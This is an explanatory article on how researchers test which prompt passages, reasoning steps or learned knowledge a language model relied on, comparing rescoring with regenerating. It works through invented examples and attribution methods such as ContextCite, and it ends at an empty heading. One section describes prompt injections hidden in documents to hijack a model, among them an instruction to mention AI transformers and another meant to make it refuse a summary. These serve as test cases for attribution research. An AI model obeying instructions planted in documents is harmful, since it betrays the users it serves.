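# Rescoring or regenerating the answer when testing what a language model relied on

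## What is a counterfactual test of a language model, and what are its two forms?

A counterfactual test of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is an experiment on an answer the model has already given. A researcher changes something the model had available, such as a document in its prompt, and checks whether the model would still give that answer. If it wouldn't, the model probably relied on what was changed. People run these tests mostly for practical reasons. A doctor may want to know whether a summary came from the patient's record or from the model's general training. A developer who has tried to delete dangerous knowledge from a model needs to check whether it is gone.

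A counterfactual test takes two main forms. In rescoring, the researcher keeps the original answer and measures the probability the model assigns to it after the change. In regenerating, the researcher has the model answer again and compares the new answer with the old one. The results often agree, although the two forms measure different things.

Asking a model where its answer came from is simpler than testing it from the outside, but does not make the test unnecessary. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a factual question, let them answer, and then asked whether the answer came from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Erasing or swapping the models' internal record of the document after the answer never changed the reply. Replacing the internal state left over from answering with the state from a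 different run changed the reply every time, although the document and the answer stayed the same. The reply therefore depends on some trace of how the model answered, but the experiments leave open whether that trace reflects the source the model used or only the sources it had available.

In an example from their materials, the question is "What is the capital of France?" When the document reads "The capital of France is Tokyo", a model told to follow the document answers "Tokyo". When the document is an unrelated one about snow melting on hills, the same model answers "Paris", which it can only have learned in training.

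### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so the model's earlier output becomes part of its input.

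The simplest way to pick a token is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. More often, the software samples a token at random according to the probabilities, so "all" comes up about 44% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so lowering the temperature makes the top token more probable. In the textbook's example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally probable.

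Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, but this need not produce the most probable text overall. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) points out that a word that is second-best at one step may begin a more probable sentence. Greedy decoding can also produce different outputs from the same prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-8B processed eight copies of a prompt together, and the output diverged from that of a solo run at token 58, though three larger batches matched the solo run. Small rounding differences in the arithmetic can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports similar divergence across types and numbers of graphics chips, and much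 less of it when the computation runs at higher numerical precision.

### How a model scores a text it did not choose

The same computation can run on any text. The researcher feeds the model a question followed by a given answer and looks up, at each position, the probability the model assigned to the token that comes next. Each prediction is based on the given tokens before it, even where the model assigned a different token a higher probability. Researchers call this teacher forcing, a term that Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, trace to work by Williams and Zipser in 1989. It takes little compute, because the whole text is available from the start and the model can score every token in a single pass. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026), a study of plagiarism detection, scores a suspect text this way with and without a possible source placed before it.

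The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For long texts that product becomes vanishingly small, so researchers work with its logarithm, the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum:

log P(answer | prompt) = Σ log P(token *t* | prompt, answer tokens before *t*)

A log-probability of zero means the text is certain, and lower values mean it is less probable. Suppose the model has the Tokyo document and answers "It is Tokyo", and the three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 (invented numbers). The whole answer then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Its log-probability is the sum of the tokens' natural logarithms, −0.69 − 0.11 − 0.22 = −1.02.

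Each term in that sum takes the earlier tokens of the answer as given. When a model writes freely, it builds on its own tokens instead. Researchers first discussed this difference as a problem of training, because developers usually train models by teacher forcing, on text that people wrote. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) argued in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that an early mistake in free writing can put a model in a situation it never encountered in training, where further mistakes follow quickly. They proposed mixing the model's own tokens into the training text. Ranzato and colleagues named the problem exposure bias.

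Researchers have disputed how much harm exposure bias does. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) questions whether the problem is serious, and Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, treats it as a failure to generalise rather than a separate defect. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) argues that errors do accumulate and that perplexity, a standard score computed by teacher forcing, does not reflect them. Developers still work on the problem. In one current approach, which *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) applies to heavily compressed models, a stronger model corrects a weaker one on text the weaker one wrote.

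### Where to intervene

A counterfactual test combines an intervention, the change made before the test, with a way of reading the result. Researchers intervene in three places.

The prompt, the text that the model receives, is the easiest thing to change. In the example, a researcher deletes the sentence about Tokyo or swaps it for another. Much of the work on context attribution uses changes like these. Context attribution means scoring the parts of a prompt by how much they led the model to its answer, which differs from finding parts that support the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) stresses this difference with the example of a model that gets a fact wrong because it misreads a passage, so that the passage causes a false statement that no passage supports.

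Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. Asked for the capital of France, such a model might write: "The document gives Tokyo as the capital. I should follow the document. So the answer is Tokyo." A researcher can cut this text short or alter a sentence in it, and Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did both in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They were concerned that the answer might already be settled before the model writes the reasoning, in which case damaging the reasoning should make little difference to the answer.

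The remaining place is the model's weights, the numbers, set during training, that hold what it has learned. If a researcher removes a sentence from the prompt or the reasoning, the model may still be able to supply the missing information from its weights. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore erase the content of a reasoning step from the weights. This is a form of unlearning, altering a trained model so that it loses specified knowledge. In the example, the researcher would take the run with the document about snow, where the model answered "Paris" unaided, and try to erase the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

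Researchers need to check an intervention on the weights before interpreting its result, because the change may have missed its target or damaged the model more broadly. Tutek and colleagues measure whether the erased step has become less probable, whether answers to other questions stay the same, and whether the model still does as well on a general knowledge exam.

### How to read the result

Rescoring measures how probable the original answer still is after the context changes. If we remove the Tokyo document and score "It is Tokyo" again, the first two tokens might keep their probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, while "Tokyo" falls from 0.8 to 0.001. The log-probability of the answer then goes from −1.02 to −7.71, a drop of about 6.7. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use this log-probability drop to judge whether an attribution method has found the passages that matter. To test a single statement in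 a long answer, they score only that statement and leave everything the model wrote before it in place. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes measuring such drops as the dominant approach to context attribution.

Studies compute the score in different ways, which changes the numbers. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, average the log-probability over the tokens of the answer, which would turn the drop of 6.7 into one of 2.2. Averaging makes long and short answers easier to compare, but it also gives a single decisive word less weight in a long answer.

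Regenerating shows what the model would say after the change. Without the Tokyo document, it would presumably write "It is Paris", a replacement that the drop of 6.7 does not reveal. Someone then has to decide whether the new answer differs in substance from the old one, which is easy with Tokyo and Paris but harder with two paragraphs of prose. Pan and colleagues use an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, alongside the log-probability drop. Regenerating also works without token probabilities, which rescoring needs and some companies that sell access to models do not disclose.

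When a model writes a chain of thought, the researcher can either keep or regenerate the reasoning that follows a change. Suppose the researcher changes the first sentence of the reasoning to "The document gives Paris as the capital." To rescore, the researcher keeps the later sentences, including "So the answer is Tokyo", and measures the probability of the final "Tokyo". To regenerate, the researcher discards everything after the changed sentence and has the model continue from there. The model may answer "Paris", or it may go back to the document and correct the mistake. A continuation from a given point to a final answer is called a rollout. Lanham and colleagues regenerate when they insert a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning and have the model write the rest.

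The forced answer lies between rescoring and regenerating. The researcher freezes the reasoning written so far and makes the model answer without reasoning further. Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning after every sentence and asked for the answer each time. They argue that if the answer stops changing early on, the later sentences had no part in producing it. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, applied both forced answers and regenerating to the same reasoning texts. For the forced answer, they cut the reasoning off at each sentence, added a phrase that prompts a final answer, and collected 100 answers. For regenerating, they sampled 100 full rollouts that kept the sentence and 100 in which the model wrote something else in its place, at a temperature of 0.6.

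A hundred sampled answers form a distribution, and comparing two distributions takes a different tool from comparing two sentences. The usual one is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions *P* and *Q* over the same possible answers it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(answer) × log [P(answer) / Q(answer)]

and it equals zero only when the two are the same. If 90 of 100 answers were "Tokyo" and 10 "Paris" before the change, and 20 were "Tokyo" and 80 "Paris" after it, the divergence of the first distribution from the second is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives about 1.36, so it matters which distribution a study puts first.

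The same measure works on the model's probabilities for the next token, without sampling. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) use it this way in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* to test whether an edit to the weights has disturbed knowledge it should not have changed. They compare the model's probabilities before and after the edit, at the last token of an unrelated question. They do this partly because scoring a single reference answer ties the test to one wording. A model that answers "MIT" is right even if the reference says "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

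When the possible answers are few and short, scoring and free generation can give nearly the same result. In a test by Afendulev and colleagues with two labels, "context" and "knowledge", the label with the higher log-probability matched the word the model generated in at least 99.6 per cent of cases. The two methods can differ more on longer texts. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) involves no intervention, but it compares four models both by the probability they give to human-written replies and by how closely their own replies resemble those replies. Llama-3.2-3B was clearly ahead of Qwen2.5-3B on the first measure, but the study found no clear difference between them on the second.

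## Why can rescoring and regenerating give opposite verdicts?

Rescoring and regenerating can disagree about the same answer for two main reasons. First, each token a model writes depends on the tokens before it, and rescoring keeps those earlier tokens while regenerating replaces them. Second, a model can word the same answer in many ways, and rescoring tests only the original wording.

### What rescoring keeps fixed

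Call the original answer R, its tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, the original context C and the changed context C′. Rescoring computes the same sum over tokens as before, with C′ as the prompt:

log P(R | C′) = Σ log p(rₜ | C′, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

When we score the whole answer, conditioning each token on the original tokens before it causes no error. The sum also includes terms for those earlier tokens, so an opening that has become improbable lowers the total. That total is the log-probability of the model writing exactly that text.

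The problem arises when researchers test one later statement, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, and add up only the terms for that statement. An opening that the model would now hardly ever write doesn't lower this score.

Suppose a user gives a model a document on local history and asks when the town's mill closed. The model answers "1932, during the Depression". With the document, it gives "1932" a probability of 0.9, and once it has written "1932" it gives "during the Depression" a probability of 0.8. Without the document, the probability of "1932" falls to 0.1. The probability of "during the Depression" after "1932" stays at 0.8, because the model knows from training when the Depression was. (All these numbers are invented, and we can treat each phrase as a single token.)

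| Quantity | With the document | Without the document | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "1932" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Probability of "during the Depression" after "1932" | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.72 | 0.08 | 2.2 |
| Share of new answers with "during the Depression" | 0.72 | 0.08 | 2.2 |

If we rescore "during the Depression" on its own, we find no drop and might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the phrase. But if we let the model answer again many times, the phrase falls from 72% of answers to 8%. Rescoring the whole answer does detect the change. The drop is ln(0.72/0.08) = ln 9, or about 2.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and all of it comes from the date.

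The last row of the table assumes that no other date leads the model to mention the Depression. In general, the share of new answers with the phrase is a sum over every date the model might write:

P(phrase | C′) = Σ p(date | C′) × p(phrase | C′, date)

Rescoring the phrase measures only one factor in this sum, the probability of the phrase after "1932". Suppose instead that the model without the document writes "1932" 10% of the time and some other Depression year 50% of the time, and adds the phrase with the same probability, 0.8, after any of them. The phrase then appears in 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of new answers instead of 8%. The rescored numbers would stay the same, because they don't cover answers with a different year.

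### Direct and total effects

Statisticians faced the same problem long before language models. They distinguish the total effect of a change, measured when everything downstream can respond, from its direct effect, measured with the steps in between held fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference with a birth-control pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill may raise the risk of clots directly, but it also lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies, which raise it. A study of the total effect could therefore make the pill look harmless even if it promotes clots in every woman who takes it.

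In the mill example, the change is removing the document, the step in between is the date, and the outcome is the phrase about the Depression. Rescoring the phrase with the original date left in place measures the direct effect, which is zero. Regenerating measures the total effect, a fall of 0.64 in the probability of the phrase. All of that fall is an indirect effect through the date.

Which number matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to cite a source for "during the Depression" should probably use the direct effect, since the document may never mention the Depression. Finding out what users would read if the document were removed requires the total effect.

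Pearl distinguishes a controlled direct effect, which holds the intermediate step at a value the researcher chooses, from a natural direct effect, which holds it at whatever value it had before the change. Rescoring a model's own answer measures a natural direct effect, because the model wrote the opening when it still had the source. Scoring a sentence that a researcher wrote measures a controlled direct effect, and the result can depend heavily on what the sentence contains.

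Pearl shows that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models but need not otherwise, so a researcher can't always measure two of them and work out the third. For example, suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only together with aspirin. The patient doesn't recover if we give the drug but keep aspirin at zero, its level without the drug. Nor does the patient recover if we withhold the drug but give the aspirin, assuming that aspirin alone is no cure. Both natural effects are therefore zero, but the total effect is not, because a patient who is given the drug normally also takes aspirin and recovers.

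The direct effect also depends on the direction of the change. If we start from the treated patient and take away the drug but keep the aspirin, the recovery disappears, so the direct effect is as large as it can be. A language model could behave the same way if a phrase needed both the document and an earlier sentence based on it. We would then find a large direct effect if we removed the document and kept the answer written with it, but none if we added the document and kept the answer written without it.

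Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the direct and indirect effects of hints on models that reason before answering. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. For the direct effect, they added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it, and recorded how much the probability of the hinted option rose. For the indirect effect, they left the hint out and inserted the reasoning the model had written with it. They did this for cases where an automatic judge found no mention of the hint in the reasoning, though their check by hand showed that the judge missed many mentions.

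With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three of the smaller models tested, on all three sets of questions. Which effect was larger varied with the model, the question set and the type of hint. With that hint, the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two of the sets, and the direct effect was larger for gemma-3-4b-it on two. The direct effect was generally larger when a line of metadata gave the answer away, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a subtle pattern of black squares beside the correct options in the example questions. So a researcher who has only the direct effect can't apply a standard correction to get the total.

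The total and direct effects also differ within a single chain of thought. Bogdan and colleagues describe their regenerated rollouts as measuring the total effect of one sentence on another. To get closer to the direct effect, they kept the reasoning text fixed, blocked the model from attending to one sentence, and measured how its predictions for each later sentence changed. Across 20 reasoning texts, the average rank correlation between the two measures was only 0.20. It rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, which have less text between them to carry an indirect effect. Some of the mismatch is noise, because the rollouts are random samples.

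Sampling noise is a good reason to keep the text fixed when measuring the direct effect. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies models that reason in internal states instead of words. It scores the correct answer by teacher forcing after each intervention, so that differences between random samples can't be mistaken for effects of the intervention.

### One answer in many wordings

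The other source of disagreement is that a language model spreads its probability over exact strings, while we usually care about what the answer means. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of one answer compete for a fixed amount of probability. In one of their examples, a question asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the sensible option on the list is "whirlpool bath". A model may well give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also sensible but isn't on the list. Similarly, they report that GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but ranks "Canada" first if the other option reads "U.S. of A.".

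The remedy in principle is to add up the probabilities of all the wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning *m* this way:

P(m | C) = Σ P(s | C), summed over all strings *s* that express *m*

In their illustration, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, so it names Paris with probability 0.9. Each string must include the token that ends the answer. Otherwise the probability of "Paris" would include that of "Paris, France", and adding the two would count some answers twice.

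To turn this into a counterfactual test, suppose those are the probabilities when the prompt contains an old quiz sheet full of one-word answers. When we remove the sheet, the model returns to a chattier style. "Paris" falls to 0.05, "It's Paris" rises to 0.85 and "London" stays at 0.1. If the original answer was "Paris", rescoring shows its log-probability dropping by ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. That is slightly more than in the mill example, where the model did lose the information. If we regenerate and group the answers by meaning, the model still names Paris 90% of the time.

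A little algebra separates the two parts of the drop. The probability of a string is the probability of its meaning times the probability of choosing that wording for it, so

drop in log P(R) = drop in log P(m) + drop in log P(R | m)

The first part on the right is zero here and the second is ln 10, but rescoring gives only their sum. The two parts can also cancel, so the original wording keeps its probability while the model mostly stops giving that answer. For example, if the original run produced a rare wording with a probability of 0.05, that probability could stay the same after the change even if the model no longer produced any of the more common wordings of the same answer.

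The result also depends on which answer the model happened to give in the original run. Had it answered "It's Paris", rescoring would have shown a rise of about 0.75 nats instead of a drop. Averaging the drops over many sampled original answers removes this dependence, but still counts a change of style as a change of answer. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that the drop for a single text can be negative, but the average over texts sampled from the original distribution approaches the KL divergence, which can't be negative. In our example, that divergence is about 0.85 between the distributions over strings, but zero between the distributions over meanings.

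Park and Zhou (2025) give a more general account of the problem in *A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces*. They argue that single tokens often lack the meaning needed for a sensible causal question, so they define effects on events, such as "this text is about politics". An intervention has an effect on an event if it changes the event's probability. Removing the quiz sheet changes the probability that the answer is the string "Paris", but not the probability that the answer names Paris. A researcher has to decide which event to study before choosing a test.

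This kind of change can happen even when the prompt loses no information. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gives a medical illustration in which one prompt yields "urgent review" with probability 0.45 and "immediate escalation" with 0.15. When the same information is reworded, the probabilities become 0.20 and 0.40. The favoured phrase changes, but the total for the urgent category stays at 0.60. Deleting a passage also changes a prompt's style and layout, so some of the drop that follows may come from a similar shift between phrases with the same meaning.

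Summing over wordings is hard in practice because nobody can list every way of saying something. Kuhn and colleagues instead sample answers and group two together if a smaller language model classifies each as implying the other. On 300 pairs that they labelled by hand, the classifications were right about 93% of the time on one set of questions and 96% on another. Because this method samples answers, it has the drawbacks of regeneration, and mistakes in the grouping can also affect the result.

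### When the tests agree

The two tests must agree when the answer is a single token, the model writes nothing before it, and no other token expresses the same answer. The sum then has only one term, and with enough samples, the share of new answers that match the old one approaches the probability that rescoring computes. The two-label test by Afendulev and colleagues, where the two methods almost always matched, came close to meeting these conditions.

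The sampling settings also have to match. Researchers usually rescore with the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1, but Bogdan and colleagues, for example, sampled at 0.6. At that temperature, a token with a probability of 0.9 against a single rival at 0.1 is sampled about 97.5% of the time. They also set top-p to 0.95, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach 95%. If the software applies top-p after the temperature, as is usual, the rival is never sampled. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a fall in that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.51 doesn't change the answer, though rescoring shows a drop of 0.57 nats.

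Rescoring and regenerating can disagree even on a short answer if the model writes something before it. Many evaluations ask for a letter from A to D and read off the probabilities for the first token, but a chat model may begin with a phrase like "My answer is". *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the letter that had the highest first-token probability with the option the model chose in its written answer. For Llama2-7b-Chat, an older model, they differed on 51.4% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam. The model's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by the first token. A researcher who removed a passage and checked only the first-token probabilities would often be tracking an answer the model would not have written.

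Listing the possible answers in the prompt reduces the problem of alternative wordings, because it steers the model towards the listed strings. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, showed that unlisted wordings can't change which option comes first if the total probability of all unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the unlisted strings have at most 0.10 between them. Even if they were all synonyms of "puddle", its total would be only 0.45, still below 0.55.

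The quiz-sheet example fails this check badly. After the removal, "Paris" has a probability of 0.05 and "London" 0.1, and other strings share the remaining 0.85. Scoring only the two listed strings would pick London, although the model names Paris in nine answers out of ten. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt included the options and two worked examples, and the models were trained to follow instructions, unlisted wordings could have changed the result in at most 5% of cases. Putting more probability on the listed answers did not always make the models more accurate, and it made some less accurate. Passing the check ensures only that the ranking of the strings matches the ranking of their meanings.

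Without such precautions, the two methods often disagree even on simple tasks. In *Agree to Disagree?*, Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tested whether six models use the right pronoun for a person. In one version, they put each possible pronoun into a ready-made sentence and checked which one made the sentence most probable. In the other, they let the model continue the text freely and checked the first pronoun it used. The two versions gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases. On one of the three datasets, their results were almost uncorrelated for nearly every model and pronoun.

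They suggest that models might rarely write the ready-made sentences themselves, so scoring tests them on text they would seldom produce. Some of the conflict may also come from the crude rule of judging free text by its first pronoun, which can refer to someone else. No source was removed in this experiment, so it shows how far scoring and generation can differ before any intervention adds to the difference.

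### When removing one source changes nothing

Rescoring and regenerating can also agree and both mislead. Suppose the prompt contains two documents that each say the mill closed in 1932. The model gives "1932" a probability of 0.9 with both documents or with either one, and 0.1 with neither. If we remove either document alone, the log-probability doesn't drop and the new answers look like the old ones. We would conclude that the model relied on neither document, even though the answer depends on having at least one of them.

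Philosophers call this overdetermination. In the standard example, which Halpern (2014) discusses in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have been enough to burn the forest down, so removing just one would not have prevented the fire. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) finds that in this case only the lightning and the match together pass the "but for" test, meaning that without them there would have been no fire.

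A better way of reading the result won't help, because the problem is that only one of the two documents was removed. Removing both brings the probability of "1932" down to 0.1, which either test will detect. But a researcher doesn't usually know in advance which passages duplicate each other, and with twenty passages there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations to search.

Halpern also describes a measure of partial responsibility that he developed with Hana Chockler. If a candidate wins 11–0, no single vote is decisive. Five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before one voter's choice became decisive. The degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed, so each of the eleven voters has a responsibility of 1/6. Likewise, each of our two documents has a responsibility of 1/2, because it becomes decisive once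 we remove the other.

The opposite case, in which a model needs two passages together to reach an answer, also distorts the scores. Removing either passage produces the full drop, so adding the two scores would count the same loss twice. *Causes and Explanations*, an account of causation by Halpern and Judea Pearl, includes a similar case in which two arsonists each drop a match and the forest burns only if both do.

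A model's stored knowledge can substitute for the second document. If the model learned the mill's history in training, removing the text changes little, even if the model took the date from that text the first time. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts a method that removes one passage at a time and records the drop in log-probability. If a passage accounts for less than an equal share of the total drop, the adapted method labels its content as the model's prior knowledge.

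That is a reasonable guess when each fact appears only once in the prompt. But with our two documents, removing either one alone causes no drop, so the method would attribute the date to the model's memory even if the mill never appeared in its training data. Removing both documents would settle that case, because the model could no longer answer. If it could still answer, its stored knowledge was sufficient, but we would not know whether it had used that knowledge or the documents in the original run.

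## How do the two tests judge what a model took from its prompt?

Researchers who want to know which passages in a prompt led to an answer mostly use rescoring, turning the drops in the answer's log-probability into a score for each passage. Others regenerate the answer. In studies that use both tests, the results mostly agree on which attribution methods work best, although the scores for individual passages can differ a good deal. Both tests can fail when the model has already learned what a passage contains.

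### Scoring sentences by random removal

Much of this work builds on ContextCite, the attribution method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2024. It splits the documents in the prompt into parts, usually sentences, and deletes a random selection of them, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half. The model then rescores its original answer using only the sentences that remain. After at least 32 such random deletions, ContextCite fits a simple formula that predicts the probability of the answer from the sentences present:

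log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …

Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, and *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if not. Fitting the equation gives the constant *b* and the weights *w*, and each sentence's weight is its score. The left side is the logit of *p*. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, but logits can take any value, so they are easier to predict with a sum of weights.

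The fitting procedure, called LASSO, penalises large weights and so pushes most of them to exactly zero. This is appropriate when an answer depends on only a few sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found is usually the case. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least two, and few sentences did, even in long documents. The number of random deletions needed therefore grows mainly with the number of relevant sentences and only slowly with the length of the document. In one of their examples, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

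Random deletion partly solves the problem of duplicate passages. In the example of the two documents about the mill, the probabilities of 0.9 with either document and 0.1 with neither are 2.2 and −2.2 on the logit scale. Removing one document at a time gives each a score of zero. Random deletion removes both a quarter of the time, so the average logit is 2.2 when the first document is present and 0 when it is absent. The fit therefore gives each document a weight of about 2.2, ignoring the small LASSO penalty.

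The benefit fades with more copies. When five documents give the same date, only one deletion in 16 removes all of the other four, and each document's weight shrinks to about 0.27. The formula also fits badly because it sums effects that aren't additive. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this problem when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest setting aside a few deletions to check how well the formula predicts them.

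Deleting a sentence can also change what its neighbours mean. One published example is "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the middle sentence, "He" refers to John, so the text now falsely says that John visits San Francisco. Any change in the answer would then come partly from that false statement. Regenerating the answer has the same problem because it starts from the same altered text.

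### Two measures of whether the scores are right

To compare attribution methods, Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* sentences with the highest scores and records how far the log-probability of the original answer R falls:

drop = log P(R | all sentences) − log P(R | all but the top *k*)

A larger drop means the method found sentences that mattered more. The other measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests the whole set of sentence scores. The researcher makes several random deletions, adds up the scores of the remaining sentences each time, and computes the rank correlation between these totals and the probabilities of the original answer. A perfect method gets 1, which means that higher totals always go with higher probabilities.

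On both measures, ContextCite with 32 deletions matched or beat the alternatives that Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried. One alternative scored sentences by how much the model attended to them while writing. It came close to ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for a smaller model, Phi-3-mini.

Both measures use more rescoring to judge a rescoring method, so they show whether the scores predict changes in the probability of the original answer, but not whether the model would give a different answer. At *k* = 1, removing each sentence in turn always achieves the best possible result on the first measure, because that measure defines the best sentence as the one whose removal causes the largest drop.

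Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that scoring a single statement misses effects that pass through the earlier text. Their example is the answer "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite would probably trace the first sentence to the document, which gives the year of birth. But the model can work out the age from its own first sentence, so the second may appear to have no source.

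### Finding a planted instruction

A stronger check is to use a planted passage known to have caused the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document to hijack the model. One was an instruction, placed in an article about the Transformers comic books, to mention the transformer architecture used in AI. They kept only the attacks that worked and checked whether ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score.

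The researchers report that ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. That fits the three sets of attacks taken together, but the rate varied between them. Against Phi-3-mini, it was 90% for 20 attacks that the researchers wrote by hand and 85% for 22 attacks that an optimisation program produced. Against Llama-3-8B, ContextCite succeeded in 90 of 91 cases with another kind of optimised attack, and this larger set raises the overall figure.

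Prompt injection is probably an easy case for rescoring, because a successful attack often makes the model write something it would otherwise almost never write. The change was subtler in one of the failures, where the planted text told the model to mention 10-ball in an answer about a Japanese pool player and left most of the answer unchanged. The planted text ranked among the top three sentences but not first.

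Another failure may not have been a mistake. The attack used planted text to try to make the model refuse to summarise an article about Tupper Lake, New York, and the model refused. ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire, but the model still refused after the researchers removed the planted text.

### Cheaper and finer forms of rescoring

Removing one passage at a time is slow for long prompts, since a prompt with 100 passages takes 101 passes through the model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) describes several ways to speed this up. Their software reuses stored computations for the text before the removed passage. It can also test whole paragraphs first, then sentences only in the paragraphs that caused the largest drops.

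The software can also have a smaller model do the scoring. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. Together, the shortcuts made scoring more than 300 times faster. Using a smaller model suits rescoring in particular, because it can score an answer that a large model wrote. If we asked the small model to answer again, it would write its own answer, and the comparison would mix the effect of the passage with the difference between the models.

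Liu and colleagues judged the shortcuts mainly by how well they identified the passages whose removal caused unusually large drops in the large model's own scores. That is a fair test of an approximation, but it assumes that removing one passage at a time correctly shows which passages the model relied on.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, make rescoring more sensitive. They also keep the original answer and remove one sentence at a time, but they compare the model's probabilities for every possible next token at each position, instead of only the token in the answer. Their measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a version of the KL divergence that gives the same result in both directions and can't become infinite. For two distributions *P* and *Q* with average *M*, it is

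JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ D(*P*‖*M*) + ½ D(*Q*‖*M*)

Suppose a token in the answer has a probability of 0.5 whether or not a sentence is in the prompt, but removing the sentence moves the remaining 0.5 from another token to a third. The log-probability drop is zero, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.5 bits. The sentence's score is the sum of the divergences over the tokens in the answer. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" contributed most to the score of the sentence that mentions the pair of wings.

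Rescoring detects where the model would have been inclined to write something else, but it doesn't follow what would have come next, because it returns to the original answer after each token.

Li and colleagues tested their method against the sentences that each dataset marks as evidence for the correct answer. Averaged over the comparisons, it was about 10.7% more accurate than earlier methods at picking a marked sentence. This check doesn't depend on rescoring, but the model doesn't always get the correct answer from a marked sentence. If it used another sentence, a correct attribution would count as an error.

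When every sentence gets a tiny score, Li and colleagues suggest reporting that the model used no passage as evidence, because it probably answered from memory or the passages were irrelevant. That may often be right, but duplicate passages can also produce tiny scores, so a tool that follows this advice could report that an answer lacks evidence when more than one passage supports it.

### Comparing new answers with the old one

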